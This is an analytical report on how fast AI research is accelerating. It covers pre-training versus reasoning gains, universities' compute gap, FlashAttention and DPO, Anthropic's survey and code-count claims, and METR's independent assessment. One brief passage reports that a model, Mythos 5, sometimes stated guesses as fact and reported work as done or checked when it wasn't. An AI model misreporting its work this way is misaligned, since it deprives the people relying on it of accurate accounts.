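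### What pre-training measures miss

Ho and colleagues' estimate of about 3x a year covers only pre-training. Measures of how well a model predicts text also can't show R1's gains, because reinforcement learning doesn't aim to improve text prediction. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* deliberately excludes reinforcement learning as a change that efficiency can't really capture.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* tries to capture it anyway, by estimating how much more pre-training compute OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the company's first reasoning model. The estimate is around 10x on three math and science benchmarks. The same method would probably give a much lower figure on a benchmark like SimpleQA, where R1 gained only five points. The 10x figure also leaves out the extra compute needed to run reasoning models, which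 write longer answers.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes post-training and finds gains of 16x to 60x a year between 2023 and 2025. It tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute. A 10x gain from reasoning, spread over two years, is about 3.2x a year. Multiplying that by 3x a year from pre-training gives about 9.5x, still short of 16x. Better data may account for part of the rest. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that people wrongly credit many such gains to algorithms, and that datasets were vital even to the switch to reinforcement learning.

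Copying probably explains some of it too. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open models on 800,000 examples, which gave them much of R1's reasoning ability. MIRI's method could count this as a large reduction in training compute, even though the larger model had done most of the learning. A lab whose coding tools speed up environment building could therefore improve its models quickly without changing a pre-training estimate. A catch-up estimate would mix that lab's gains with those of labs that copied it.

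## Academia's shrinking share of frontier advances

Universities employ many able AI researchers but own few chips. If labor were the main limit on progress, they should still be producing a fair share of frontier advances. They now produce almost no frontier models, which suggests that compute is the main limit. Neil Thompson, who studied the shift with Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed for a 2023 paper in *Science*, told MIT Sloan that academics were getting "priced out".

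By that paper's count, companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. In image recognition, the average industry model in 2021 had 29 times as many parameters as the average academic model.

In 2025, companies alone produced 87 of the 95 models on Epoch AI's list of notable models, collaborations between companies and universities produced five, and universities alone produced one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the list had no academic models in 2024.

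Published papers show the opposite pattern. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 6,517 conference papers on large general-purpose models and sorted them by the senior author's employer.

| Output | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 91.6% | 1.1% |
| Conference papers on large general-purpose models, 2022–24 | 22% | 74% |
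| All AI publications, 2024 | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| 100 most-cited AI publications, 2024 | 6 | the most of any sector |

Industry had 19 of the 100 most-cited publications in 2022 and six in 2024. The drop is probably due more to companies publishing less of their best work than to a decline in its quality. Earlier, papers with company authors drew about twice as many citations as others, according to *Who is leading in AI* (2023).

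### Chips on campus

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. Respondents could typically use one to eight GPUs for days at a time. 85% had no budget for renting chips in the cloud, and 41% could not spread a job over several machines. One respondent reported waiting up to two or three days for a GPU. Only 17% said they pre-trained models of under a billion parameters.

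Eight A100s, among the better chips that universities commonly have, would need about 128 years at peak speed to do 10^25 operations, the low end for frontier training runs in 2025. Anthropic's R&D compute budget is about $5 million a year per employee, enough to buy about 59 machines with four A100s each at the $85,000 per machine that Khandelwal and colleagues report.

Better engineering can recover some of this. Khandelwal and colleagues benchmarked nearly 3,000 combinations of model, hardware and training settings, and the best settings were on average 4.3 times as fast as the defaults. On four A100s, a one-billion-parameter model would take 18 days to train instead of 41. A coding agent could run such a search for any university group. But no software can shorten the 128 years, because that figure is already calculated for chips that are never idle.

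Hao and colleagues found a median of four GPUs per accepted paper, with no significant difference between academic and industry papers. Industry dominated only among the papers that used the most total computing power. The median may be too low, since only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used. Hao and colleagues could compare the stated number with the author's own answer for 140 papers, and 46% of those had used more GPUs than they reported.

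Universities are unlikely to close the compute gap with frontier labs using their own money. Allen and Taufer report that research spending at the median American computing department with a PhD program rose about 50% between 2020 and 2025, not adjusted for inflation. The compute used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months, which would multiply it roughly 4,000 times over five years. The pilot of the US government's shared computing program for AI research supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026 the government awarded $35 million for the program's permanent operations center, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's central estimate of the cost of GPT-4.5's final training run.

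### What else universities lack

Universities and frontier labs differ in talent as well as compute. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls unequal access to compute a main driver of the divide in AI research, but says that the concentration of skilled people also contributes. Almost 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took industry jobs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, and high pay at frontier labs helps explain why. If the best researchers leave, universities may have less research talent than their headcount suggests.

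The movement of new AI PhDs into industry may have reversed. According to a summary of Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada grew 22% from 2022 to 2024, and the new PhDs went into academia rather than industry. Academia's output of models hasn't recovered, which is weak evidence against the brain-drain explanation. Two years is a short time, though, and new graduates can't replace senior researchers.

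Universities also know less than labs about what works. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, whereas about half of those in 2020 came with open code. An academic group can therefore spend months on a problem that a lab has already solved or abandoned. Labs have data that universities can't get, such as records of how millions of users respond to a model. Secrecy also distorts the evidence on academia's share of advances, because outsiders can't see which academic ideas the labs use.

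Building a frontier model takes a large engineering team, but academic projects are small. In Hao and colleagues' survey, the median project had four contributors and lasted about four months. Only 1.5% of the papers they collected presented software tools, so publishing doesn't seem to reward much of the work that keeps a large training run going. Coding agents could relieve this labor shortage.

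Epoch AI's count of notable models favors companies. Its staff pick the models by hand, for state-of-the-art results, historical significance or many citations, so a better way of training models can't appear on the list unless someone also trains a notable model with it. Researchers can develop an important method without a large company's compute. Google researchers invented the Transformer, but its experiments ran on one machine with eight chips. Some university groups could have matched that, so a shortage of compute doesn't explain why no university found it first.

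A cleaner test of whether universities lack only chips would give them chips and change nothing else. Switzerland has come close. Khandelwal and colleagues confirmed that its universities would soon share 10,000 H100s, enough at peak speed to do 10^25 operations in about 12 days. Stanford HAI's count of models for 2025 nevertheless includes none from Switzerland and only two from Europe, one French and one British. This is evidence that universities need more than chips, but it is weak because many projects share the Swiss machines and one year is a short time.

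### FlashAttention

Labs have adopted methods from universities, and FlashAttention is probably the clearest case. In the attention step, a Transformer compares every token in a text with every other, producing an N × N table of scores for N tokens. The table takes 16 MB at 2,048 tokens and 1 GB per layer at 16,384 tokens, according to ICLR Blogposts' *The Evolution of FlashAttention*. A GPU has a small, fast memory next to its arithmetic units and a much larger, slower one further away. Standard code wrote the whole table to the slow memory and read it back, so the arithmetic units were idle much of the time.

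Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, a mostly Stanford team, computed the table in blocks that fit in the fast memory. This is harder than it sounds, because attention turns each row of scores into weights:

weight_i = e^(x_i) / (e^(x_1) + e^(x_2) + … + e^(x_N))

The denominator depends on the whole row, so no single block is enough to calculate a weight. The team's code keeps a running total of the denominator and rescales its earlier results each time a new block adds to it. The final answer is the same as before. In a test on a GPT-2 model, the method did 13% more arithmetic but moved 4.4 GB of data instead of 40.3 GB and finished in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

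The longest FlashAttention training run in the paper's GPT-2 comparison took 6.9 days on eight A100s, compared with 11.5 days using Nvidia's training code. The FlashAttention run used about 1,300 chip-hours, which would cost $2,650 at $2 an hour. Skilled programming was scarcer than computing power. The team had to write a kernel, a low-level program that runs directly on the GPU, and said that each new version of attention would need its own kernel and "significant engineering effort". It also warned that kernels might not carry over to new chips.

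The second version of FlashAttention didn't carry over well to Nvidia's H100 chip. It used only 35% of the chip's capacity, according to *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues), whose team included people from Meta, Nvidia, the startup Together AI and two universities. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) redesigned the algorithm again for newer hardware, and PyTorch, the software library that most AI researchers use, now offers that version as an option. Two Meta engineers and a co-author of both later versions then built their own implementation of the design. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports that it is 7.3% faster on average on Nvidia's B200 chip.

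Companies did much of the later work on FlashAttention. Moonshot had to show that Muon holds up at scale, but FlashAttention didn't need that kind of test. It gives the same outputs as ordinary attention, so a lab can check it in a short run. Approximations of attention that use less compute do change the outputs, and they have seen little use in large models.

Coding agents should help most with work like this. *AVO* (2026), which applies agents to attention kernels, says that improving on FlashAttention-4 takes deep hardware expertise, broad exploration and repetitive debugging. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes an agent-written kernel for the same generation of chips that ran 2.0 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 on one set of very short jobs. Most of that gain came from the time FlashAttention-4 needs to launch each job, and the kernels themselves were about equally fast.

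### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a post-training method that changes the model, so a lab has to test whether it works at scale. Developers usually teach a model what people prefer by showing people pairs of answers, training a second model to predict which answer they will choose, and then using reinforcement learning to raise the second model's score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), also from Stanford, removes the second model and the reinforcement learning.

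The derivation starts from the best possible result of the usual method, which is a model whose probability for an answer y is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π_ref is the model before this training, r is the reward for the answer, β sets how far the model may move from its starting point, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Z is far too expensive to compute, since it covers every possible answer. But people's choices depend only on the difference between two rewards, and Z cancels out of the difference. What remains is a loss that needs only the two answers in each pair:

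loss = −ln S(β [ln(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − ln(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))])

where y_w is the answer people preferred, y_l is the one they rejected, and S squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start both logarithms are zero, so the model gives the human choice a 50% chance. Training pushes that figure up by making the preferred answer more likely, compared with the starting model, and the rejected one less likely.

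The Stanford team tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, small enough for a university group to fine-tune. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to those from PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method, 58% of the time. The team left tests on models "orders of magnitude larger" to future work.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta used DPO on Llama 3, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters, nearly 70 times as many as the largest in the Stanford tests. Meta found that DPO took less compute than PPO on large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. It also had to modify DPO to keep training stable, by leaving formatting tokens out of the loss. A university group could not have learned this about a model of this size.

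### Extra labor with and without chips

Methods like these show that labor without much compute can supply ideas. Some arithmetic helps with the separate question of whether universities' lack of frontier models is evidence about coding speedups. Suppose all universities together had ten times the research labor of one frontier lab and a thousandth of its experiment compute. Both numbers are invented, and a thousandfold difference is far outside the range where Greenblatt trusts his formula. The table gives the universities' rate of algorithmic progress as a multiple of the lab's, alongside the lab's gain from four times the labor.

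| Formula | Universities' progress relative to the lab's | Lab's gain from 4x labor |
|---|---|---|
| CES, σ = 2, labor weight 0.55 | 3.1x | 2.4x |
| Cobb-Douglas, labor exponent 0.55 | 0.16x | 2.14x |
| CES, σ = 0.5, labor weight 0.55 | 0.002x | 1.7x |
| Cobb-Douglas, labor exponent 0.3 | 0.016x | 1.5x |

If σ were 2, universities would be well ahead of the lab, and they don't seem to be. This is some evidence against the higher of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ, 2.58, but not strong evidence, because universities have ten times as many researchers spread over hundreds of groups, who duplicate a lot of work.

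The other three formulas all put universities far behind, but they give different gains for the lab from its extra labor, and those gains don't follow the order of the rows. The formula that puts universities furthest behind gives the lab a larger gain than the last one does. Knowing only that universities lag is therefore not enough to distinguish between the three. The inference is weaker still if it relies on counts of frontier models, since a group without the chips for a final training run can't produce one however good its methods are.

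Faster coding adds labor at a lab that already has the chips. A lab with $5 million of R&D compute per employee could pay for nearly 1,900 runs per employee each year at the size of FlashAttention's GPT-2 test. For ideas like FlashAttention, it would run out of people to write the kernels long before it ran out of chips.

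## Eight times the code at Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic reported that its staff were about four times as productive with AI and were merging eight times as much code, but that AI had not doubled the pace of its progress. All three claims could be true, because coding is only part of research, which also needs compute.

### The fourfold survey

The fourfold figure comes from a staff survey that Anthropic reported in the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Individual answers varied widely. Anthropic was checking whether the model had crossed a threshold in its safety policy, which is met if AI roughly doubles the pace of the company's progress. It estimated that the speedup in progress was below 2x, mainly because promising ideas still need compute for tests at scale.

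One of Anthropic's own measures seemed to suggest otherwise. Its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index showed its models improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the run-up to Mythos Preview as before, depending on where the company placed the break in the trend. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains and concluded that the gains came from human research done without significant help from AI. It withheld the details, so the public can't check this conclusion.

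Anthropic also followed up early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. In a separate survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it.

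Greenblatt wrote in a reply published by Redwood Research that the 4x was very unlikely to be serial labor acceleration, which Greenblatt estimated at 1.55x with low confidence. If that acceleration had really been 4x, Greenblatt's median forecast for automated coding would have dropped from four years away to about 1.3 years. Greenblatt's main complaint was that outsiders couldn't tell what the 4x meant, because Anthropic hadn't published the question or said how long people spent answering it.

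Greenblatt also objected to Anthropic's argument that even if AI did cause the faster improvement in capabilities, earlier models would be the cause, not Mythos Preview. Greenblatt called this backward, because if weaker models had sped up research that much, a stronger one should speed it up even more.

Anthropic clarified in June that the 130 research staff had estimated their output "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". Taken literally, this excludes the extra tools that lead people to overestimate AI's help, so the answers should be close to serial labor acceleration. But Anthropic suspects many respondents didn't think carefully about the definition, and expects the true gain in March was somewhat below 4x.

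An earlier Anthropic survey had similar problems. Anthropic used it in its February 2026 risk report to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In its May review, METR said the survey provided little evidence about the risk. It criticized the sample size, the coarse answer options and the framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative answer.

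METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but only because of later evidence, such as its own tests of the model. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It also noted that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR objected to a survey that Anthropic had used as reassurance, while Greenblatt objected to one that looked alarming if taken at face value. Neither survey is strong evidence of how large the speedup is.

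### Counting merged code

Code counts don't depend on people's judgment of their own speed. In its June post, Anthropic reported that the typical engineer merged 8x as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Code per person was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 2.5x that level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8x in the first quarter of 2026.

Anthropic calls the 8x figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, but some of the new code does work that nobody would have done by hand. In April, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic had presumably left the work undone because it wasn't worth four years of an engineer's time, so counting it as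 four years of output would exaggerate the gain.

The count also covers only merged code, so it probably leaves out many of the throwaway scripts researchers write for single experiments. It includes work on Anthropic's products, which does little for algorithmic progress.

In the June system card for its next frontier model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said the speedup from AI was still "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall pace. It said the gains were mostly in engineering execution rather than research judgment. The company keeps many of its measures of this speedup private for competitive reasons.

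The June post includes some evidence about the models' judgment. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone down a wrong path, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the models can often spot a poor choice, but they are far from replacing a researcher who is choosing well.

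Checking the model's work also takes people's time. In a sample of 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5, Anthropic found 41 cases in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't.

### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

In July 2026, Kwa estimated how much an eightfold increase in code raises a researcher's total output. He assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and that AI doesn't speed up anything else. Under Cobb-Douglas, research output is then

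U = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 2.83

where the 8 is the growth in code and the 1 is the unchanged amount of other work. U is the serial labor acceleration.

The result depends heavily on how much of a researcher's time is assumed to go to coding. It would be 2.0x if the share were a third and 4.3x if it were 70%. Kwa is very uncertain about the share and says a more thorough analysis should vary it.

The elasticity of substitution between coding and a researcher's other work, σ, matters much less. The CES version of the calculation is

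U = [0.5 × g^(σ−1) + 0.5]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

where g is how much faster AI makes an hour of coding and M is the growth in code. Anthropic published M, which is 8, so each value of σ implies one g and one U.

| σ | Implied speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8.0x | 50% | 2.83x |
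| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

If σ is 0.5, code is of little use without other work to go with it, so a researcher whose coding gets faster cuts it to 17% of her time. She then writes eight times as much code only if each hour of coding produces 23 times as much. Her gain comes mostly from the extra time for other work. If σ is 2, code can stand in for much of the other work, so she raises coding to 83% of her time and has to code only 4.8 times as fast to write eight times as much. Her total output grows by nearly the same amount in both cases.

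The estimate depends little on σ partly because of luck. Kwa shows that small changes in σ have almost no effect when code has grown by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to 8. If code output reached 20x, the same formulas would give estimates of 3.4x for σ = 0.5 and 6.0x for σ = 2. Code counts will therefore become harder to interpret if the growth continues.

### Why strict complementarity doesn't fit

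If σ is 0 (strict complementarity), even instant coding could at most double a researcher's output, so she would need at most twice as much code. The eightfold increase would then be impossible unless she wrote code she didn't need.

Kwa goes further and argues that σ is at least 0.5. A lower value would mean that AI speeds up coding more than 23x and that Anthropic's contributors now spend less than 17% of their time coding. He finds both unlikely. Anthropic could check this by measuring how its staff spend their time. If coding still takes about half of it, σ is close to 1.

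The argument assumes that people divide their time in the way that most helps research. Someone confident that coding and other work are strict complements could instead conclude that most of the new code is useless. Even if Kwa is right, his σ describes only substitution between tasks within a researcher's week, not between research labor and experiment compute, which Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

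### How much of the eightfold increase is real

AI probably speeds up writing simple, low-stakes code more than writing code that people have to get right. Kwa assumes that the speedup for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code. If each kind took half of coding time before AI, people now write low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. The total number of lines is still 8 times what it was, but the code is worth only about 6.2 times as much, and research output is 2.49 times as high. Varying the low-stakes share from 30% to 90% gives research output of 2.33x to 2.66x.

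AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. Kwa takes 1.83x as a rough central figure, which reduces the 8x to 4.4x and research output to between 1.84x and 2.08x. He doubts that the effect is much larger. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5x, so longer code can't easily explain the later rise to 8x. But he concedes that researchers who no longer have time to read their code may let it bloat further.

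Some of the new code, like the barely useful tools that Kwa sees at METR, might be worth only 5–20% as much as ordinary code. If half of Anthropic's lines were worth nothing, the real increase would be 4x and research output would be 2.0x its earlier level.

Researchers may also code more than they should because working with agents is fun. Kwa doesn't quantify this effect, but it can be estimated with his formula. Suppose a researcher writes eight times as much code partly because she has raised her coding time from 50% to 75%, leaving half as much time for other work. Under Cobb-Douglas, her output is (8 × 0.5)^0.5, or 2.0x, instead of 2.83x.

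The people counted in the average may also have changed. Anthropic divides its code by the number of people who contributed any in the past twelve months. If salespeople have started writing a little code, they lower the average, and the engineers' true increase is more than 8x. But if occasional contributors have stopped, the average rises without anyone writing more. If that shrank the denominator by a third, a real increase of 5.3x would appear as 8x, and the estimate would fall to 2.3x. Kwa thinks this is unlikely.

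The estimate could be higher for two reasons. If AI also makes other research work 1.3 times as fast, research output rises from 2.83x to 3.22x. And 8x may be an average for the quarter, in which case Kwa extrapolates that the code multiplier will be above 10x by the end of June. Taking all this into account, he estimates about 2.5x, and thinks a figure below 2x would require very large distortions.

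Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who worked on the developer trial, finds a 2x gain for a single researcher plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. If AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Rush says, the real increase is closer to 2.5x and "the argument falls apart". Rush is also more concerned than Kwa about who is included in the average.

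Each of Rush's assumptions is well within the range that Kwa considers possible, and together they give a research output of 2.5^0.5, or about 1.6x. That is almost the same as Greenblatt's 1.55x, though Greenblatt made that guess in April, before Anthropic published the code count. The gap between Kwa and Rush comes almost entirely from their different assumptions about how much the new code is worth. Anthropic could investigate this by, for example, having a model strip the unnecessary lines from samples of old and new code and comparing how much is left.

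### What 2.8x does to the pace of progress

Kwa uses Greenblatt's formula to convert research output into algorithmic progress. If experiment compute stays fixed, 2.83 times the research output makes algorithms improve about 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55). This is below Anthropic's 2x threshold, which Kwa concludes the company would cross when research output reached about 3.5x.

But the threshold is for the pace of AI progress as a whole, including the third of it that Greenblatt attributes to larger training runs. On that basis, 2.83x makes overall progress about 1.5 times as fast, and crossing the threshold takes 5.3x rather than 3.5x. The table shows the same calculation for each estimate. Its last column uses a labor exponent of 0.2, which is roughly what Anthropic's spending on staff and compute implies.

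| Estimate | Research output | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress | Overall progress, labor exponent 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey, taken literally | 4x | 2.15x | 1.75x | 1.21x |
| Kwa, 8x at face value | 2.83x | 1.77x | 1.51x | 1.15x |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5x | 1.66x | 1.44x | 1.13x |
| Kwa, adjusted for wordier code | 1.84x–2.08x | 1.40x–1.50x | 1.27x–1.33x | 1.09x–1.11x |
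| Rush's assumptions | 1.58x | 1.29x | 1.19x | 1.06x |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | 1.55x | 1.27x | 1.18x | 1.06x |

Every estimate of overall progress is below 2x, so even the most generous reading of Anthropic's survey is consistent with the company's claim that AI hasn't doubled its pace. If Greenblatt's exponent is right, Amodei's June guess of 20–30% fits the lower estimates, but if the exponent is 0.2, it fits only the 4x survey figure. Even an outsider who knew the exact value of Anthropic's code couldn't estimate its effect on overall progress without knowing how much progress depends on labor.

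Kwa doesn't find a speedup below the threshold reassuring. By his calculation, AI would have to automate more than 90% of coding before Anthropic crossed it. The threshold also excludes acceleration from the lab's growing compute. If experiment compute grew eightfold over two years while research output reached 3.5x, research would move 5.1 times as fast by the time AI's own contribution reached 2x.

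Anthropic's public assessment changed little over the summer. In the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model's ability to speed up the company's internal AI research was in line with current trends.

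## METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

When Anthropic made that September judgment, a small METR team was already at the company studying how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI caused most of the change.

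This pace is faster than any of the estimates from code counts and staff surveys implied. But those estimates were based on what researchers produce, while METR's was based on how good the models are. METR's figure therefore includes everything that made Anthropic's models improve faster. Faster coding is one possible cause, along with extra chips, new staff and changes in training methods.

### Eleven weeks of access

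Between August 12 and October 29, METR kept a small team at Anthropic, with a combined workload of roughly 2.5 full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about fifteen staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyze the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

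METR worked from records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to try Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic could also decline individual requests. One of the most useful things METR got was the date each model became available to most employees, which let it put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. These are also the right dates for studying AI's effect on research, because a model starts helping staff when they get access, which can be well before its release.

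Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material covers key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders would need this material to tell whether coding, chips or something else had been holding Anthropic back. They might still be unable to tell after seeing it, since METR says much of it has several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers are also very uncertain.

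### The 1.9x estimate

The main public evidence of acceleration at Anthropic comes from AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa points out. The result also depends on which models METR included and what it assumed about the benchmarks. The estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed, and METR says most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. This assumption matters because an index like this has no natural unit. A small gain in ability can take a model from solving few of a benchmark's tasks to solving most of them if the tasks are about equally hard, but the same rise in score takes a larger gain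 if some tasks are much harder than others.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that it was about 1.7x in an earlier Anthropic system card and rose to about 1.9x when METR added newer internal models. The public models alone were consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The internal models make a lasting change in that rate look more likely. One large training run or one very good method could cause a single jump, but a lasting change means that the lab keeps finding improvements faster than before.

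When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so including their scores would distort the comparison. METR also warns that Anthropic had an unusually slow period before late 2025 and that its models are approaching the maximum score on many of the benchmarks.

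METR's conclusion of "around twice" also draws on the redacted evidence, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x. The finding applies to well-specified tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is broader than what METR measured.

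### Reasoning models as a rival explanation

Another explanation for the break in Anthropic's trend is that it could be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later than it did at OpenAI. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests this in a running comment thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). The ordinary Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses only public models, shows a similar break for OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI's scores started rising about twice as fast when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration, the industry's best models should now be improving four times as fast as they did before 2024, but each lab seems to have sped up only once.

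Nostalgebraist notes that nobody credited coding agents for the first acceleration, because the agents weren't good enough yet. OpenAI's researchers also use coding agents heavily, so if agents caused Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI's scores should show a second break, but they don't in the public data.

However, the public data leave out unreleased models, and METR's case for a lasting acceleration relies partly on those. The explanation also has to allow for a delay of about eight months between the release of Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025 and the break. This isn't a serious problem, because a lab could easily take that long to scale up reinforcement learning.

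METR accepts part of this account. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI took over as the main cause by October 2026. But OpenAI's faster pace also lasted well beyond its first reasoning model, so the continued rapid rise in Anthropic's scores doesn't show that AI is now the cause. Figures for each stage of training could help, because it would count against nostalgebraist's explanation if pre-training had sped up as much as reinforcement learning. METR saw separate data on the two stages, but its public report gives no acceleration figures for either.

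### What staff said

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. At that share, AI alone would account for a speedup of about 1.8x if the true overall speedup is 2x, 1.24x if it is 1.3x, and 2.6x if it is 3x.

METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If METR is right, the lab's compute multipliers must have grown faster than before. The finding is therefore directly relevant to algorithmic progress, broadly defined to include better data and post-training.

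The interviews suggest how faster coding could have contributed to the speedup. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that coding an idea used to take a day or two, so staff skipped some experiments, and that with AI they test far more ideas. Another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI.

Tadepalli quotes another researcher as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code." This suggests that code used to limit that researcher's work, which supports the view that coding tools have sped up research. It also suggests that even faster coding would help this researcher very little. For example, if coding now takes a tenth of someone's week, making it instant would raise their output by at most 11%.

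So far, AI has mostly helped people do research rather than doing it for them. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although some researchers saw "signs of life".

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff voting by emoji reaction estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treats this as very loose evidence. In April, Greenblatt thought a 4x answer from Anthropic's staff corresponded to a serial labor acceleration of about 1.55x. If the October answers were too high by the same factor, the actual acceleration would be about 4.7x.

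METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a more careful measurement of a narrower question. Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8x.

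This design avoids two problems that spoiled METR's second trial with developers. Participants never have to work without AI, and they can't hold back tasks they don't want to do by hand. But the study covers only one task, which is mostly programming and has a result that anyone can check by timing the script. It also compares two AI models with each other, so it doesn't show how much either one helps over using no AI. If research as a whole had sped up by 1.8x between the two models, overall progress would be 1.25 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, with experiment compute fixed. The gain on work other than programming is probably smaller.

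### Cotra's inference about labor

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates in three steps that Anthropic's researchers must be working perhaps 10x faster if AI has doubled the pace of progress.

The first step is to convert the speedup in overall progress into a speedup in algorithmic progress. To double the overall pace, algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast if they account for two thirds of progress, as in Greenblatt's model, or 3 times as fast if they account for half. Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x to allow for uncertainty about how large the speedup is and how much of it came from AI.

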